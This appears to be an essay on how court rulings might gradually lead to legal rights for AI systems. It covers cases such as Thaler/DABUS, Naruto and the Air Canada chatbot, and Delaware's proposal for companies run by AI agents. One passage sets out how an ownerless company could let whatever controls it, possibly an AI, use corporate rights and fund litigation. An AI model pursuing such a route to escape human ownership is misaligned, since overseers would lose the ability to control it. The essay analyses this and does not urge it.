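For court rulings to lead step by step to legal rights for AI systems, several things have to happen. A judge has to say something about an AI system itself, rather than its owner or the people who read its output. A later judge, often in another branch of law, has to accept the remark as authority. And whoever it disadvantages has to leave it unchallenged, as the county's lawyers did when they conceded that railroads were persons.

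Judges have borrowed from one another, but so far mostly to justify refusals, and each borrowing has made it a little easier for the next court to refuse. The trial judge who refused Thaler's copyright cited the ruling against Naruto the monkey. The judges in Happy's case relied on the ruling about the chimpanzees. A court cited the case of Blackie the cat in ruling that a police dog could not be sued. The American patent judges took their definition of "individual" from a case about torture, and the judges in the Perplexity case took a definition of "person" partly from the firearms laws.

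Justice Beach's decision that a machine could be an inventor was the most favourable ruling, but five judges reversed it the next year. The American court gave South Africa's patent for DABUS two dismissive sentences. In the speech cases, Judge Conway used Justice Barrett's remarks about content moderation, but as a reason to hold back. Judges in cases involving AI systems also keep their rulings narrow, as Judge Smith did in the Perplexity case.

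Commentators such as Stanger and Schneier are less careful, repeating the mistaken claim that Air Canada itself called its chatbot a separate legal entity. Davis's headnote spread in much the same way, but the Air Canada claim would be harder for a lawyer to use, because anyone who looked up the decision would find that the airline lost.

The ruling most likely to start a gradual extension of rights to AI might not mention AI at all. It could come from a minor dispute, such as one over a licence fee, involving a company with no human members. The company's opponent would argue that a company's constitutional rights belong to the people behind it, and that this company has no people behind it. Field faced no such argument because everyone knew the railroads had shareholders. A judge could avoid the problem by ruling that registration is enough, as the Supreme Court in effect did for a railroad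 in 1853. Whatever controlled the company could then use nearly all of a company's rights, and no statute denying personhood to AI would apply, since the company would be the person. An ownerless company would also have money for lawyers and a steady supply of small disputes, which AI systems otherwise lack.

That case needs ownerless companies to exist first, which depends more on legislatures than on judges. Novelli and colleagues find that writing about AI personhood covers whole bundles of rights when people are optimistic about the technology and narrows to single rights when they are not. Legislators also have financial motives. Spotlight Delaware reports that taxes and fees from companies bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI commission that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit" to that income, and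 that she wants to make the form permanent law if the trial goes well.

The public would have little information for judging the trial. Quinn points out that the draft would exempt many of the records companies submit from Delaware's freedom of information law, so outsiders would depend mainly on reports from the committee that had approved the companies. Opposition has also come from Washington, where James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October 2026 to ask for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). By 19 November nobody had introduced the bill.
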